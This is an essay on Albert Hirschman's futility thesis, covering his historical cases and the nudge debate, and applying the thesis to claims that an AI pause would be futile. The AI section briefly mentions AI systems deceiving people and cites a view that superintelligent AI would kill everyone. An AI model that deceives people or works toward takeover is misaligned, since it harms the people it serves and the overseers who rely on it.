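# Hirschman's futility thesis and the claim that AI regulation or a pause would change nothing

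## What the futility thesis says, and Hirschman's three historical cases

The futility thesis is the claim that a reform will not noticeably reduce the problem it addresses because it will leave the deep structure it targets unchanged. The economist Albert O. Hirschman named the argument in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of how people have argued against reform since the French Revolution. He discussed it alongside two other standard objections, the perversity thesis, which claims that a reform will worsen the condition it aims to improve, and the jeopardy thesis, which claims that a reform is not worth making because it endangers an earlier achievement.

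Futility arguments are now common in debates about artificial intelligence. Some people say that a pause in building more powerful AI systems would achieve nothing because somebody else would build them anyway. Others say that rules for AI developers would achieve nothing because developers could get round them. Hirschman called all three theses "reactionary", but an argument with that label can still be correct. His own examples of futility arguments are older, and they differ from one another much more than one might expect from their shared name.

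### Hirschman and the attack on the welfare state

Hirschman was over seventy when he wrote most of the book. According to The Society Pages, he was the son of German Jews in Berlin, fled the Nazis at eighteen, fought for the Spanish Republic, and helped refugees cross the Pyrenees until the Gestapo found out and he had to leave by the same route. He later worked on Europe's postwar reconstruction at the US Federal Reserve Board, advised in Colombia for four years, and then taught at Yale, Columbia, Harvard and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He died in 2012.

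The book grew out of a panel that the Ford Foundation assembled in 1985, just after Ronald Reagan won a second term, to discuss what people were calling the crisis of the welfare state. Meldolesi (2020), in *¡Finalmente, un manifiesto!*, quotes Hirschman recalling that he was "intensely unhappy" about the country's direction and wrote the early chapters in a combative mood. Hirschman said in The American Prospect that he "wanted to help stem the neo-conservative tide of the eighties." So he chose his cases as an opponent of the people in them, which is one reason to check his readings against the original texts.

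At the Ford meeting the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf recalled a 1949 lecture by the English sociologist T. H. Marshall, who divided citizenship into three parts and assigned each to a century. The eighteenth century brought civil rights such as free speech and equal justice, the nineteenth brought political rights as more people got the vote, and the twentieth was bringing social rights, meaning a minimum of education, health and economic security. Dahrendorf thought Marshall had been too hopeful about social rights. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that previewed the book, Hirschman (1988) replied that all three advances, not just the last, had provoked an ideological counterattack. The French Revolution's declaration of rights met opposition from the start, a large literature disparaging the masses and parliaments accompanied the spread of the vote, and the third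 counterattack was against the welfare state. Hirschman then looked for arguments that turned up in all three.

Hirschman later found that reformers had matching bad habits, and wrote a chapter about them. According to Santiago Gerchunoff's prologue to *La retórica reaccionaria* (2021), an Argentine edition of the book, Hirschman then asked the publisher to replace "reaction" in the title with "intransigence". The publisher refused because it thought the word too strange for American readers, though several foreign editions used it.

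### One reform, three objections

Hirschman describes the futility thesis as the claim that "attempts at social transformation will be unavailing" and that any change that does occur is "surface, façade, cosmetic". Its best-known expression is the French saying that the more things change, the more they stay the same. Hirschman also liked a joke from communist Eastern Europe: under capitalism man exploits man, and under communism it is the other way round.

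A seat-belt law shows how the theses differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year die on the roads and that belts would save 200 of them if everyone drove as before. A critic who argues perversity says that belted drivers will feel safer and drive faster, and that the extra crashes will kill 300 people, raising the total to 1,100. A critic who argues futility says the extra crashes will kill 200, leaving the total at 1,000. A critic who argues jeopardy can accept that deaths will fall to 800 but object that the law intrudes on a personal freedom that earlier generations fought for.

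The perversity and futility versions share a mechanism and differ only in the size of the effect, and people do confuse them. The economist Sam Peltzman is known for the idea that safety rules make drivers careless. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, Sunstein (2022) points out that Peltzman reported in 1975 that this carelessness offset the rules' safety benefit. That is a finding of futility, although the same mechanism is often used to argue for perversity.

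The example also shows that a futility claim always involves a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the measure. Suppose 1,000 people died the year before the law and 1,000 the year after. If growing traffic would otherwise have raised the figure to 1,200, the law saved 200 lives even though the total did not change.

Hirschman thought it hard for one person to argue both perversity and futility about the same reform, since a measure with no effect cannot also have a terrible one. He observed that different critics usually make the two arguments. A perverse effect is itself a reason to reject a reform, whereas a futile reform only wastes the resources spent on it. A blog essay, *Thoughts on Albert O. Hirschman's The Rhetoric of Reaction (1991)* (2013), illustrates the difference. Its author used to collect signatures for Amnesty International, and met men who called a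 petition for a political prisoner a nice idea that could not possibly make a difference. The author wondered why they would choose not to sign if signing and not signing were equally futile. The men needed a further premise, perhaps that signing takes time or distracts from something more useful. Someone who opposes an expensive reform as futile can point to the expense, but it still has to be part of the argument.

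### Tocqueville on what the Revolution changed

Hirschman's earliest case comes from the French politician and historian Alexis de Tocqueville. Most of Tocqueville's contemporaries, whether they admired the French Revolution or hated it, saw it as a complete break with the past. He disputed much of this view in *The Ancien Regime and the French Revolution* (1856). His main thesis, contained in one chapter title, was that administrative centralisation "Is an Institution of the Ancien Regime" and not the work of the Revolution or of Napoleon's empire.

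Over several generations, the French kings had taken local government away from nobles and towns and given it to royal officials, the intendants, who answered to a central council. By 1789 many nobles still had their privileges but no longer governed anything. The revolutionaries abolished the privileges and then the monarchy, but they left the habit and machinery of running the provinces from Paris, which Napoleon later rebuilt. Tocqueville also argued that many French peasants had owned their plots well before the Revolution supposedly gave them the land. He thought that without the Revolution the old social order would still have fallen, but gradually and piece by piece.

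Hirschman read Tocqueville's account of the French Revolution as a futility argument about the past. Tocqueville argued that much of the change the revolutionaries believed they were bringing to France had happened before the Revolution.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes thinks this reading is misleading. In *Treasures of Hate and Envy* (1992), he names Hirschman and the historian François Furet as intelligent readers who mistook one strand of the book for the whole. According to Holmes, Tocqueville wanted to explain both why a revolution broke out in 1789 and why France had ended up under another Bonaparte by the 1850s. The continuity of central government matters mostly to the second question, and when Tocqueville pursues it, he does treat the Revolution as a mere interruption. But elsewhere he calls it one of the vastest upheavals in the history of any great people, and writes of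 a great destruction of the past. By his own account, centralisation was the only part of the old political constitution that survived.

Holmes has the stronger argument here. If one institution survived and the rest perished, that shows that people credited the Revolution with something it did not do, but not that it did nothing. Holmes also cites Tocqueville's remark that none of the old regime's detestable institutions could have lasted twenty years if the French had been free to discuss them, which is hard to reconcile with a general belief in futility. Tocqueville blamed the worst of the Revolution on too little earlier reform, so he must have thought that reform could work.

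Tocqueville was also not the first to complain about centralisation. de Dijn (2008), in *The Intellectual Origins of Tocqueville's L'Ancien Régime et la Révolution*, traces the complaint to the legitimists, supporters of the fallen Bourbon dynasty, who had blamed France's troubles on centralisation long before his book appeared in 1856. They thought France could and should undo it. What survives of Tocqueville's case is the narrower claim, respectable as history, that the Revolution was credited with changes it did not make.

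### Mosca and Pareto on the vote

The futility argument against universal suffrage is much more sweeping. Gaetano Mosca (1858–1941), a Sicilian jurist and politician, stated it in *Elementi di scienza politica* (1896), translated into English as *The Ruling Class*. Mosca argued that every society has a minority that rules and a majority that obeys, whatever it calls its form of government.

Mosca argued that minorities rule because they are organised. A hundred people who act together will defeat a thousand who do not, because each of the thousand faces the whole hundred alone. A larger population weakens the majority further, because more people are harder to coordinate. Elections preserve the minority's advantage, since voters who want their votes to count must choose among the few candidates whom organised minorities back. Mosca therefore thought it more accurate to say that the deputy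 gets himself elected by the voters than that the voters elect him. In his view, extending the vote changes whom the minority must court and how, but the minority still governs.

Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer turned economist, agreed that a minority always rules, but added that its membership changes as old elites decay and new ones push them out. An essay in Liberty Matters (2018) quotes his remark that a future aristocracy stands opposite the ruling class and leans on the people for support, and that it is an illusion to see the people themselves as the opposing side.

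Pareto also had numbers. From tax records he worked out a rule for how many people have incomes above any given level:

N(x) = A × x^(−α)

Here x is an income, N(x) is the number of people who earn more than x, A is a constant that reflects the size of the population and the units of money, and α (alpha) determines how quickly the number of people falls as income rises. If α = 1.5, the share of people earning more than x who also earn more than 2x is 2^(−1.5), or about 35%. So if 10,000 people earn more than some amount, about 3,500 earn more than twice that amount. Both A and x cancel out of the ratio, so the share is the same at any starting income. A higher α means fewer people earn far more than the rest. With α = 2, the share is only 25%.

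If redistribution worked, it should change alpha. Pareto compared figures from England, Prussia, Saxony, several Italian cities and other places, some of them centuries apart, and found values clustered around 1.5 despite different laws and governments. He inferred that something deeper than laws or governments shaped the income curve, and that incomes would drift back to it after any attempt to flatten it. On this view, a socialist government would only change who was at the top of the curve, and the poor could make lasting gains only if total income grew faster than the population. Cirillo (1983), in *Was Vilfredo Pareto Really a Precursor of Fascism?*, also traces Pareto's conclusions about distribution to these income statistics.

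Pareto's data support the inference less well than the formula. His values of alpha ran from roughly 1.2 to 1.9 in most of his samples. At 1.2, about 44% of the people above a given income also have more than double that income, and at 1.9 about 27% do. More seriously, the governments in his data had hardly tried to redistribute. Nineteenth-century income taxes, where they existed, took a few per cent, so the figures could not show what a heavy progressive tax would do. Economists still use Pareto's formula for the upper end of the income scale but no longer treat alpha as a constant. The top earners' share of income fell in most rich countries between the First World War and the 1970s, and it has since risen again in the United States.

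Scholars disagree about whether Mosca and Pareto meant to argue that democracy is futile. The political theorist Natasha Piano, in *Elites and Democracy* (2020) and later in the book *Democratic Elitism* (2025), contends that American political scientists mischaracterized the Italians after the Second World War. In the usual account, Mosca, Pareto and their younger colleague Robert Michels founded an "elite theory" in which democracy amounts to competition between elites at elections. Piano, who calls them democratic theorists of elitism, argues that their main concern was plutocracy, rule by the rich, and that they wanted to stop people from treating a government as democratic merely because it was elected.

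Piano criticizes political science more than Hirschman, but the criticism bears on Hirschman's case. "The vote alone will leave the rich in charge" is also a futility claim, and a radical democrat could make it as a reason for going further. Pareto's early essays give this reading some support. Liberty Matters describes them as militant for free trade and full of outrage at corruption and privilege in Italy's ruling class. Scholars have not settled the matter. In *Disfigurations of Democracy*, Jackson (2021) contrasts Joseph Femia, who places Pareto in a tradition of sceptical liberalism, with less sympathetic readers such as Richard Bellamy.

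As a deputy, Mosca opposed the large extension of the Italian suffrage in 1912, and as a senator in 1925 he defended parliamentary government against Mussolini. He evidently thought that political forms make some difference. That is compatible with his law that a minority always rules, because minorities can rule well or badly and under more or less restraint. But for the same reason, the law alone doesn't show that the vote is worthless. Piano seems right that the Italians were attacking something more specific than democracy itself, though Mosca's opposition to wider suffrage makes it hard to see him as a frustrated democrat.

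Hirschman suspected that this literature had done damage. In the 1988 lecture he noted that it is easy, in hindsight, to hold the writers who disparaged the masses and parliaments partly responsible for the collapse of democracy in Italy and Germany. To the extent that the charge is fair, he added, they produced history's most striking self-fulfilling prophecy. He was speaking of a whole generation of writing, and Cirillo maintains that Pareto himself believed in freedom of thought and action until the end of his life.

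### Stigler and the welfare state

In Hirschman's third case, the critics were mostly American economists, and the fixed structure they had in mind was voting. George Stigler of the University of Chicago set out the argument in *Director's Law of Public Income Redistribution* (1970), crediting the idea to his colleague Aaron Director. According to Director's Law, public spending mainly benefits the middle class, while the poor and the rich pay for a considerable part of it.

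Stigler assumed that any group able to control the state will use it to improve its own position. Under majority rule, a winning coalition needs more than half the votes. Neither the poor nor the rich can reach that number alone, and they have little in common. People in the middle can join with either side, so almost any majority includes them, and they can demand favourable terms. The standard example is a state university. Everyone pays taxes towards it, including people on low wages, but the students come disproportionately from comfortable families. A programme intended for the poor can still end up giving most of its benefits to people who vote in larger numbers and know how to apply.

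In *The Political Economy of the Welfare State*, Buchanan (1988) put a related idea in more general terms. In what he called the "churning state", money moves between groups according to who wins the political struggle, which need have no connection with helping the worst off. Buchanan linked this to Director's Law. But he presented the churning state as an ideal type and contrasted it with another, the welfare state proper. He also wrote only that the transfers need not reach the poor, so in some cases they may.

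Food stamps and Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, are such cases, because their rules set income limits. Director's Law can therefore be at most a tendency, and even where it holds it may not amount to futility. A public pension scheme can pay most of its money to middle-class retired people and still keep many old people out of poverty. Stigler's argument is a good one for the claim that most of the money goes elsewhere, but a critic who claims that the poor are no better off has to show it programme by programme.

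Hirschman added a cruder version of the charge, which he associated with the Great Society, President Lyndon Johnson's social programmes of the 1960s. Critics said the new programmes mainly provided jobs for, in his summary, "a large group of administrators, social workers, and sundry professionals" bent on enlarging their own offices. In this version the money doesn't even reach the middle-class voter, because the people who run the programme absorb it as salaries. The critics also attacked the reformers' motives by casting them as the real beneficiaries of reform.

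This may be the easiest argument in Hirschman's chapter to check, because budgets record how much is spent on staff and how much on benefits. But a nurse's salary is a staff expense that also pays for patients' treatment, so a high wage bill does not prove that nothing reached the poor. The charge has little force against a programme that mostly posts cheques and more against one that mostly hires counsellors, where the answer depends on whether the counselling helped anyone.

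## When a futility argument deserves suspicion, and when it is sound

Checking a programme's wage bill can test one futility claim against the facts, but Hirschman mostly argued at a more general level. In his 1988 lecture, he said he did not intend to discuss the substance of the arguments against social welfare policies. He objected to the type of argument, and his critics answered him at the same general level.

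### Does repetition count against an argument?

Hirschman's main complaint was that opponents of reform use the same few arguments whatever the reform. Sunstein quotes the last chapter of Hirschman's book, where he says he wanted to "establish some presumption" that standard reactionary reasoning is frequently faulty, because people invoke it "almost routinely to cover a wide variety of real situations".

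But an argument can be both common and correct. Doctors tell patients every winter that antibiotics will do nothing for a cold, and they are right. David Gordon made this point in *Tea for One* (The Mises Review, 1996), a hostile review of a later collection of Hirschman's essays, and quoted Hirschman conceding it. Hirschman had written that showing somebody used one of the three arguments to attack a reform "by no means constitutes in and of itself a refutation".

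The concession comes from *The Rhetoric of Reaction — Two Years Later* (Hirschman, 1993), which revisits the book and its critics. One critic, the French sociologist Raymond Boudon, had attacked the book in the journal *Le Débat* in 1992, asking in his title whether rhetoric is reactionary. Hirschman replied in the same issue, and in his own title called the intransigent argument an *idée reçue*, a stock idea that people repeat without examining it. He reused part of the reply in 1993.

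How routinely critics call reforms futile does matter, though less than Hirschman hoped. Suppose, with invented figures, that 25 of every 100 proposed reforms really would be futile. If critics call all 100 futile, the chance that any given accused reform is futile stays at 25%. If they instead accuse 20 of the 25 futile reforms and 15 of the other 75, then 20 of the 35 accused reforms are futile, or about 57%. Routine use therefore makes the accusation uninformative, but it doesn't make it false. It is also a mistake to think better of a reform because its opponents called it futile.

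To show that futility arguments are usually wrong, Hirschman would have needed a record of how past ones turned out. He once did this kind of work for a perversity claim, and it produced good evidence, but only about one law. This was a Colombian land law of 1936, meant to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts said that it had led landlords to evict them. Hirschman became suspicious because people repeated this in a knee-jerk way, so he went through the historical record and concluded that the law had achieved a variety of useful things.

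Gordon also explained the repetition. A critic who shares a reformer's aims can say little except that the measure will not achieve them, so almost any practical objection will fit Hirschman's scheme. The historian Jerry Z. Muller's 1991 essay "Albert Hirschman's Rhetoric of Recrimination" had already turned the accusation back on Hirschman. Gordon overstates the point a little. Jeopardy in Hirschman's sense means danger to an earlier achievement, so the plain complaint that a bridge costs too much falls outside the scheme. But he is right about futility, which covers every claim that a measure will not work, and people will make that claim often because measures often fail.

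Classifying an argument can also distort it. Hirschman's leading example of perversity was Edmund Burke, the British politician who attacked the French Revolution in 1790. Gordon objects that Burke thought the revolutionaries' goals were destructive from the start, so Burke was not accusing them of missing good ones. The political theorist John Dunn argues in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman* (1991) that Burke's argument is closer to jeopardy than to perversity, because its central claim was that rebuilding the state on democratic lines would destroy existing civil rights. Holmes makes a similar complaint about Hirschman's treatment of Tocqueville.

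### Can a reform be both futile and perverse?

Hirschman thought critics of the welfare state contradicted one another. Charles Murray argued in *Losing Ground* (1984) that benefits gave poor Americans a reason to stop working and stay on welfare. That could happen only if the money reached them, but Stigler and others said it mostly went to other people.

An unsigned review of the book in Chronicles, a conservative magazine, doubts that the two claims conflict in practice. The reviewer says that welfare payments are too small to lift anyone into the middle class, that much of the money goes to middle-class administrators, and that the very worst off seem to get nothing. All of this could be true and the payments could still harm the people who receive them. Suppose a programme spends $100 a week on each household, with $60 going to staff and $40 to the family. The $40 may be too little to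 end the family's poverty but enough to make a badly paid part-time job not worth taking.

The moderate versions of the two arguments are compatible, but the strong versions are not, because if no money reaches the poor, none can corrupt them. A critic who uses both arguments also has to divide the money between them, since a dollar spent on an administrator's salary cannot have led anyone to stop working. Even when two critics contradict each other, one of them may be right.

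### Claims that bring about the failure they predict

Hirschman suggested that contempt for parliaments helped to destroy them in interwar Italy and Germany. In the finished book (published in Russian as *Риторика реакции*, 2010), he added that it
 also contributed to the antidemocratic turn of the Russian Revolution. This is plausible, because a parliament survives only while enough politicians, officials and voters think it worth defending. If they have heard for thirty years that it is a façade, fewer of them will take risks for it when somebody tries to close it.

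The historical evidence for this claim is thin, and Hirschman hedged it. Italy and Germany had also been through a world war, inflation and mass unemployment. Some of the most scornful writing came from France. Hirschman quotes Flaubert calling universal suffrage "the shame of the human spirit", and says Gustave Le Bon treated it as an absurd dogma in his 1895 best-seller on crowds. Yet the French Third Republic lasted until the German army defeated it in 1940. Contempt for parliaments may have helped bring them down elsewhere, but it was not enough by itself.

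The objection also applies only where the outcome depends on what people believe. Antibiotics fail against colds whatever patients think of them, whereas a strike fails if most workers expect it to. Someone who says the strike will never work may be right about the outcome but wrong about the reason, because the only obstacle was the expectation of failure. Even so, a worker who doubts that the others will join may be right, and striking alone would cost that worker a week's pay.

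### Why "no effect" is a weak objection

A critic who is right that an action would be futile still needs another premise to argue against taking it, as did the men who would not sign the Amnesty petition. That premise is usually about what the action would require people to give up. Dunn calls "no important consequences" a "far less peremptory reason" for inaction than a warning of harm.

Once a critic states the cost, one can compare it with the chance of success, which is seldom zero. Let p be the probability that a measure works, B the benefit if it does, and C the cost whether it works or not. If only the expected result matters, the measure is worth trying when

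p × B > C

A measure with a one-in-twenty chance of saving $100 million has an expected benefit of $5 million. A critic who proves that the measure will probably fail has not given a good reason to reject it if it costs $1 million, but the same proof is decisive if it costs $10 million.

The other common premise is that a weak reform may use up the time and goodwill that a stronger one needs. Sunstein thinks this argument from distraction deserves a place beside Hirschman's three, and notes that both the left and the right can use it.

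### The reformers' versions

Hirschman came to think that reformers had equivalents of all three theses. Their equivalent of futility is the claim that history is on their side. Both arguments imply that there is nothing left to decide, either because reform cannot succeed or because its opponents cannot resist it. In The American Prospect, Hirschman advised reformers to drop the claim, remarking that after the collapse of communism, history seemed to be moving against it.

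Hirschman was even keener for progressives to give up the argument from imminent danger, that disaster will follow unless a reform is adopted at once. After 1917, Western progressives often warned that the alternative to their programmes was revolution, and after 1945, advocates of foreign aid warned that poor countries would fall to the Soviet Union. Hirschman thought this argument deflected the perversity thesis, because people who think their situation is desperate won't worry much about side effects. The reviewer in Chronicles pairs it with the jeopardy thesis instead and observes that the danger is sometimes real. Chiang Kai-shek failed to carry out land reform in mainland China and ended up in exile on Taiwan.

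The counterpart of the jeopardy thesis is the belief that all reforms help one another. Hirschman asked reformers to use this argument sparingly rather than give it up, because reforms sometimes do reinforce each other. He worried that people who are sure nothing stands in the way of their reform can come to feel that nothing should. If the reform then conflicts with another value, they may be willing to sacrifice that value, and so prove the jeopardy thesis right.

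Hirschman also didn't want reformers to be frightened too easily. When Americans were discussing whether to deduct child support automatically from absent fathers' wages, as Wisconsin had begun to do, somebody circulated a long list of ways it might go wrong. Fathers might take jobs off the books, insist on abortions, or move to another state under a new identity. Hirschman thought it important to consider such responses in advance, but he pointed out that being able to imagine them is very little evidence of how often they will happen. Even if one father in ten disappeared, the scheme would still collect from the rest.

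Dunn concluded that people who are suspicious of overused arguments must also be suspicious of those that support their own beliefs. He wrote that a bias for hope is in itself "no more of a cognitive merit than a bias for despair would be".

### The dispute over nudges

In 2022 a group of behavioural scientists argued about whether some of them were using the rhetoric of reaction against nudges. Nudges are small changes in how an employer, shop or government presents a choice, without limiting what people can choose. Examples include sending a reminder letter and enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. Sunstein had a stake in the answer because he had written the best-known book on nudges with the economist Richard Thaler.

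Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who had promoted nudges themselves, argued that the approach blames individuals for problems that come from the rules and institutions around them. They said nudges often have modest effects, and thought that enthusiasm for nudging drew support away from taxes and regulation. Sunstein called their argument an example of the rhetoric of reaction, using first the futility thesis and then the perversity thesis.

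Chater and Loewenstein (2022) replied in *The rhetoric of reaction, extended* that he had it backwards. The reforms Hirschman defended, such as universal suffrage and the welfare state, were large changes to the rules of society, and Chater and Loewenstein wanted more such changes. Their doubts about nudges came from trials, and they argued that saying a measure fails "is not reactionary when it is true". They also reported a futility argument from the other side. Thaler had told them that American politics was too broken for systemic reform, which left nudges as one of the few tools available.

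The trials are more informative than the labels. In a 2022 meta-analysis that both sides cite, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of d = 0.43. The d is the difference between the average results of people who were nudged and people who were not, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 puts the average nudged person ahead of about 67% of people who were not nudged, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect.

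But researchers are less likely to publish trials that find nothing, and this inflates the average. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data and corrected for publication bias, the estimate fell to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. At 0.04, the average nudged person is ahead of about 52% of people who weren't nudged. Maier's team also found that results varied a good deal between nudges, so some may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

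Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, whom both sides also cite, avoided much of the problem by obtaining the full records of two large American nudge units, which covered 126 trials and 23 million people. Nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' own trials. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication.

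An increase of 1.4 percentage points is small but not futile. A government that sends a million letters would get 14,000 more people to act, for little more than the cost of rewording a letter it was going to send anyway. Sunstein makes a similar calculation for smoking, which kills an estimated 480,000 Americans a year. Preventing 1,000 of those deaths would reduce the total by only about 0.2%, but at his assumed value of $10 million per life, it would be worth $10 billion a year.

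The evidence for distraction is weaker than the evidence for small effects. Chater and Loewenstein cite surveys in which some people support a carbon tax less when researchers also offer them a nudge. Sunstein answers that these findings do not show that any country rejected a carbon tax because a nudge was available. The United States passed far-reaching climate legislation in 2022, and many of the people who worked for it also favoured climate nudges. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the nudges.

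Chater and Loewenstein were therefore right that the published studies had made nudges look far more powerful than they are. But the trials do not establish their further claim that individual-level changes had made no meaningful impact on savings, obesity "or indeed any other social problem". Sunstein could have made his best points, about the size of effects and the lack of evidence for distraction, without calling anyone's argument reactionary.

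### Five questions to ask of a futility claim

1. Does the critic mean no effect or a small one? Sunstein observes that people who call a nudge futile usually mean that it does little compared with the size of the problem. The more useful comparison is with the cost of the measure.

2. By what mechanism would the effect disappear? An answer makes it possible to check whether the mechanism would cancel the whole benefit or only part of it, and sometimes suggests a repair. Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argued that automatic pension enrolment can reduce total saving, because the usual default of 3% of pay is less than many workers would have chosen for themselves. They concluded in favour of compulsory saving, but an employer could also raise the default.

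3. Against what counterfactual? Nudges may look feeble beside a carbon tax and useful beside doing nothing. The right comparison depends on what would really have happened otherwise, and a critic who compares a modest reform with an ideal one should explain why the ideal one was on offer.

4. Over what period? Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so a campaign that persuades teenagers not to smoke will have prevented hardly any deaths after five years. Other effects come quickly and fade, but a benefit that lasts ten years is still a benefit.

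5. What evidence would refute the claim? If every possible government counts as rule by a minority, as it did for Mosca, then no result of extending the vote can count against his law. The doctors' claim about antibiotics is different, because a trial in which the treated patients got over their colds sooner would show that it was wrong.

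## The claim that a pause is futile because AI will be built anyway

In AI policy, a pause is a halt in building systems beyond a stated level, for a set time or until developers meet certain conditions. Opponents often say that China will build the technology anyway. When they say this, they could be making any of Hirschman's three objections.

### Three objections to a pause

Some people who say AI will be built anyway mean that the same systems would arrive at about the same time no matter who stopped, which is a futility argument. Others mean that careful developers would stop and careless ones would take the lead, making AI more dangerous, which is a perversity argument. Others mean that the United States would lose the lead it already has, which is a jeopardy argument.

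American officials mostly argue jeopardy rather than futility. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who all run leading AI companies, asked the industry to slow down. Two days later President Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the campaign a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. A slowdown can be a gift to China only if it changes who is ahead, so Trump and Leavy assume that it would have a large effect. Vice President Vance assumed the same about regulation when he warned in Paris in 2025 that too much of it "could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

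Speakers also shift from one objection to another. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance in May 2025 whether the government could pause AI if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. His answer moves from futility to jeopardy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly combines two objections in a single sentence, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. These are mainly reasons to think a pause undesirable, and he says little there about why it is infeasible. Infeasibility also differs from futility, since a pause is infeasible if nobody can get it adopted, and futile if governments adopt it and nothing changes.

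The strict versions of the futility and jeopardy theses conflict. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be a disaster cannot also think that a pause which produced one would change nothing. A more moderate version is coherent. It holds that a pause would hardly change when powerful AI arrives but would change who has it first. This is a serious objection, but it needs evidence that the country that would take the lead is close behind now and would behave worse than the current leader.

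### The substitution claim

The substitution claim is that if one developer or country stops, another will build the same thing. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives perhaps its strongest recent statement. He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," he wrote. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way to persuade them to stop, because AI is so valuable and there is no means of enforcement.

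The claim has three premises: rivals are close behind the leader, they will carry on if the leader stops, and they can do so without the leader's help.

There is good evidence that rivals are close. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. He uses them to argue against the race, saying it makes no sense to give up safety rules for a lead that disappears within months. The closer the rivals are, the stronger the futility argument becomes, but the jeopardy argument weakens because there is less of a lead to lose. A defender of the race can reply that even a few months might be decisive once AI systems start building better ones. That may be so, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) Amodei was worried about a much longer gap, comparing a country three years behind to medieval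 swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

The premise that rivals are independent is weaker. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Chinese developers may also learn from American models directly. In the transcript of a June 2025 hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a committee member says DeepSeek used distilled American models, meaning it trained its own system on their answers. A company that relies on distillation would have nothing new to copy if the leader stopped.

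Amodei also thinks the leader can affect how fast its rivals move. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he calls export controls on chips a major contributor to America's lead. In the January essay he said that nobody could stop AI, but that denying chips to autocracies could slow them down for a few years, until they made their own. Democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully. If he is right, the leader can delay its rivals significantly, because a few years is a long time in this field.

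### How long a pause would delay AI

A simple illustration shows how much the substitution claim proves. Suppose the leader pauses for T months and an independent rival is L months behind. The rival needs L months to reach the point where the leader stopped, and then continues at the leader's old pace. The most advanced AI in the world then arrives late by

delay = the smaller of T and L

If the leader has a three-month lead (L = 3) and pauses alone for six months (T = 6), the rival catches up after three months, so the delay is three months, which is small but not zero. If everyone pauses, the delay is the full six months. Pausing alone also leaves the leader three months behind when it resumes, which worries people who make the jeopardy argument.

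The figures are invented, but three months is a realistic value for L. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. It takes each open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

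Raschka's figure is only a rough guide to L, partly because he compares public models, while a halt in training would start from companies' unreleased ones. The true gap is longer than 93 days if the leader's private models are further ahead of its public ones than the rival's are, and shorter if they are less far ahead.

The 93-day figure also measures only how long ago the leader was at Kimi's present level. Kimi's developer will need longer than that to reach the leader's present level if it works more slowly. At half the leader's speed, it would take six months to close a three-month gap, and a six-month pause would then delay the frontier by the full six months. It therefore matters a great deal whether rivals depend on the leader's chips and models.

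L also depends on who stops. If all American companies pause together, Kimi is a fair stand-in for the nearest rival. But a company that paused alone would have much closer American rivals, perhaps only weeks behind, and the delay might be too short to notice. Amodei's claim about companies is therefore stronger than his claim about countries.

The value of three months would depend on how people used them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that set off the exchange with Trump, Amodei (2026) says that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Three months is much less than that. He also explains why he saw little value in the 2023 calls for a pause. Models were then too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers could not have used the time to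 study those dangers. This is also a futility argument, but it does not depend on substitution, and Amodei no longer thinks it applies. He now wants companies to slow down but not halt.

### Would the others stop?

People who want a halt mainly reply that they want the leader's competitors to stop too. A 2023 open letter called for all the key developers to pause training of the most powerful models for six months, and for governments to impose the pause if the developers would not agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, whichever country builds it. On that view, no country gains by being first, and the prospect that others would carry on is a reason to seek a treaty with them.

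If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, China's leaders have as much reason to stop as America's, but somebody would have to convince them. In the LessWrong discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's January essay, one contributor wondered what evidence would cause China to stop and how Amodei could find it. That is a better question than whether China will stop, which may depend on the evidence. Beall (2025) told a House committee that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted America to compete hard with China commercially and militarily, but thought a narrow deal on superintelligence might be possible if each side could check on the other.

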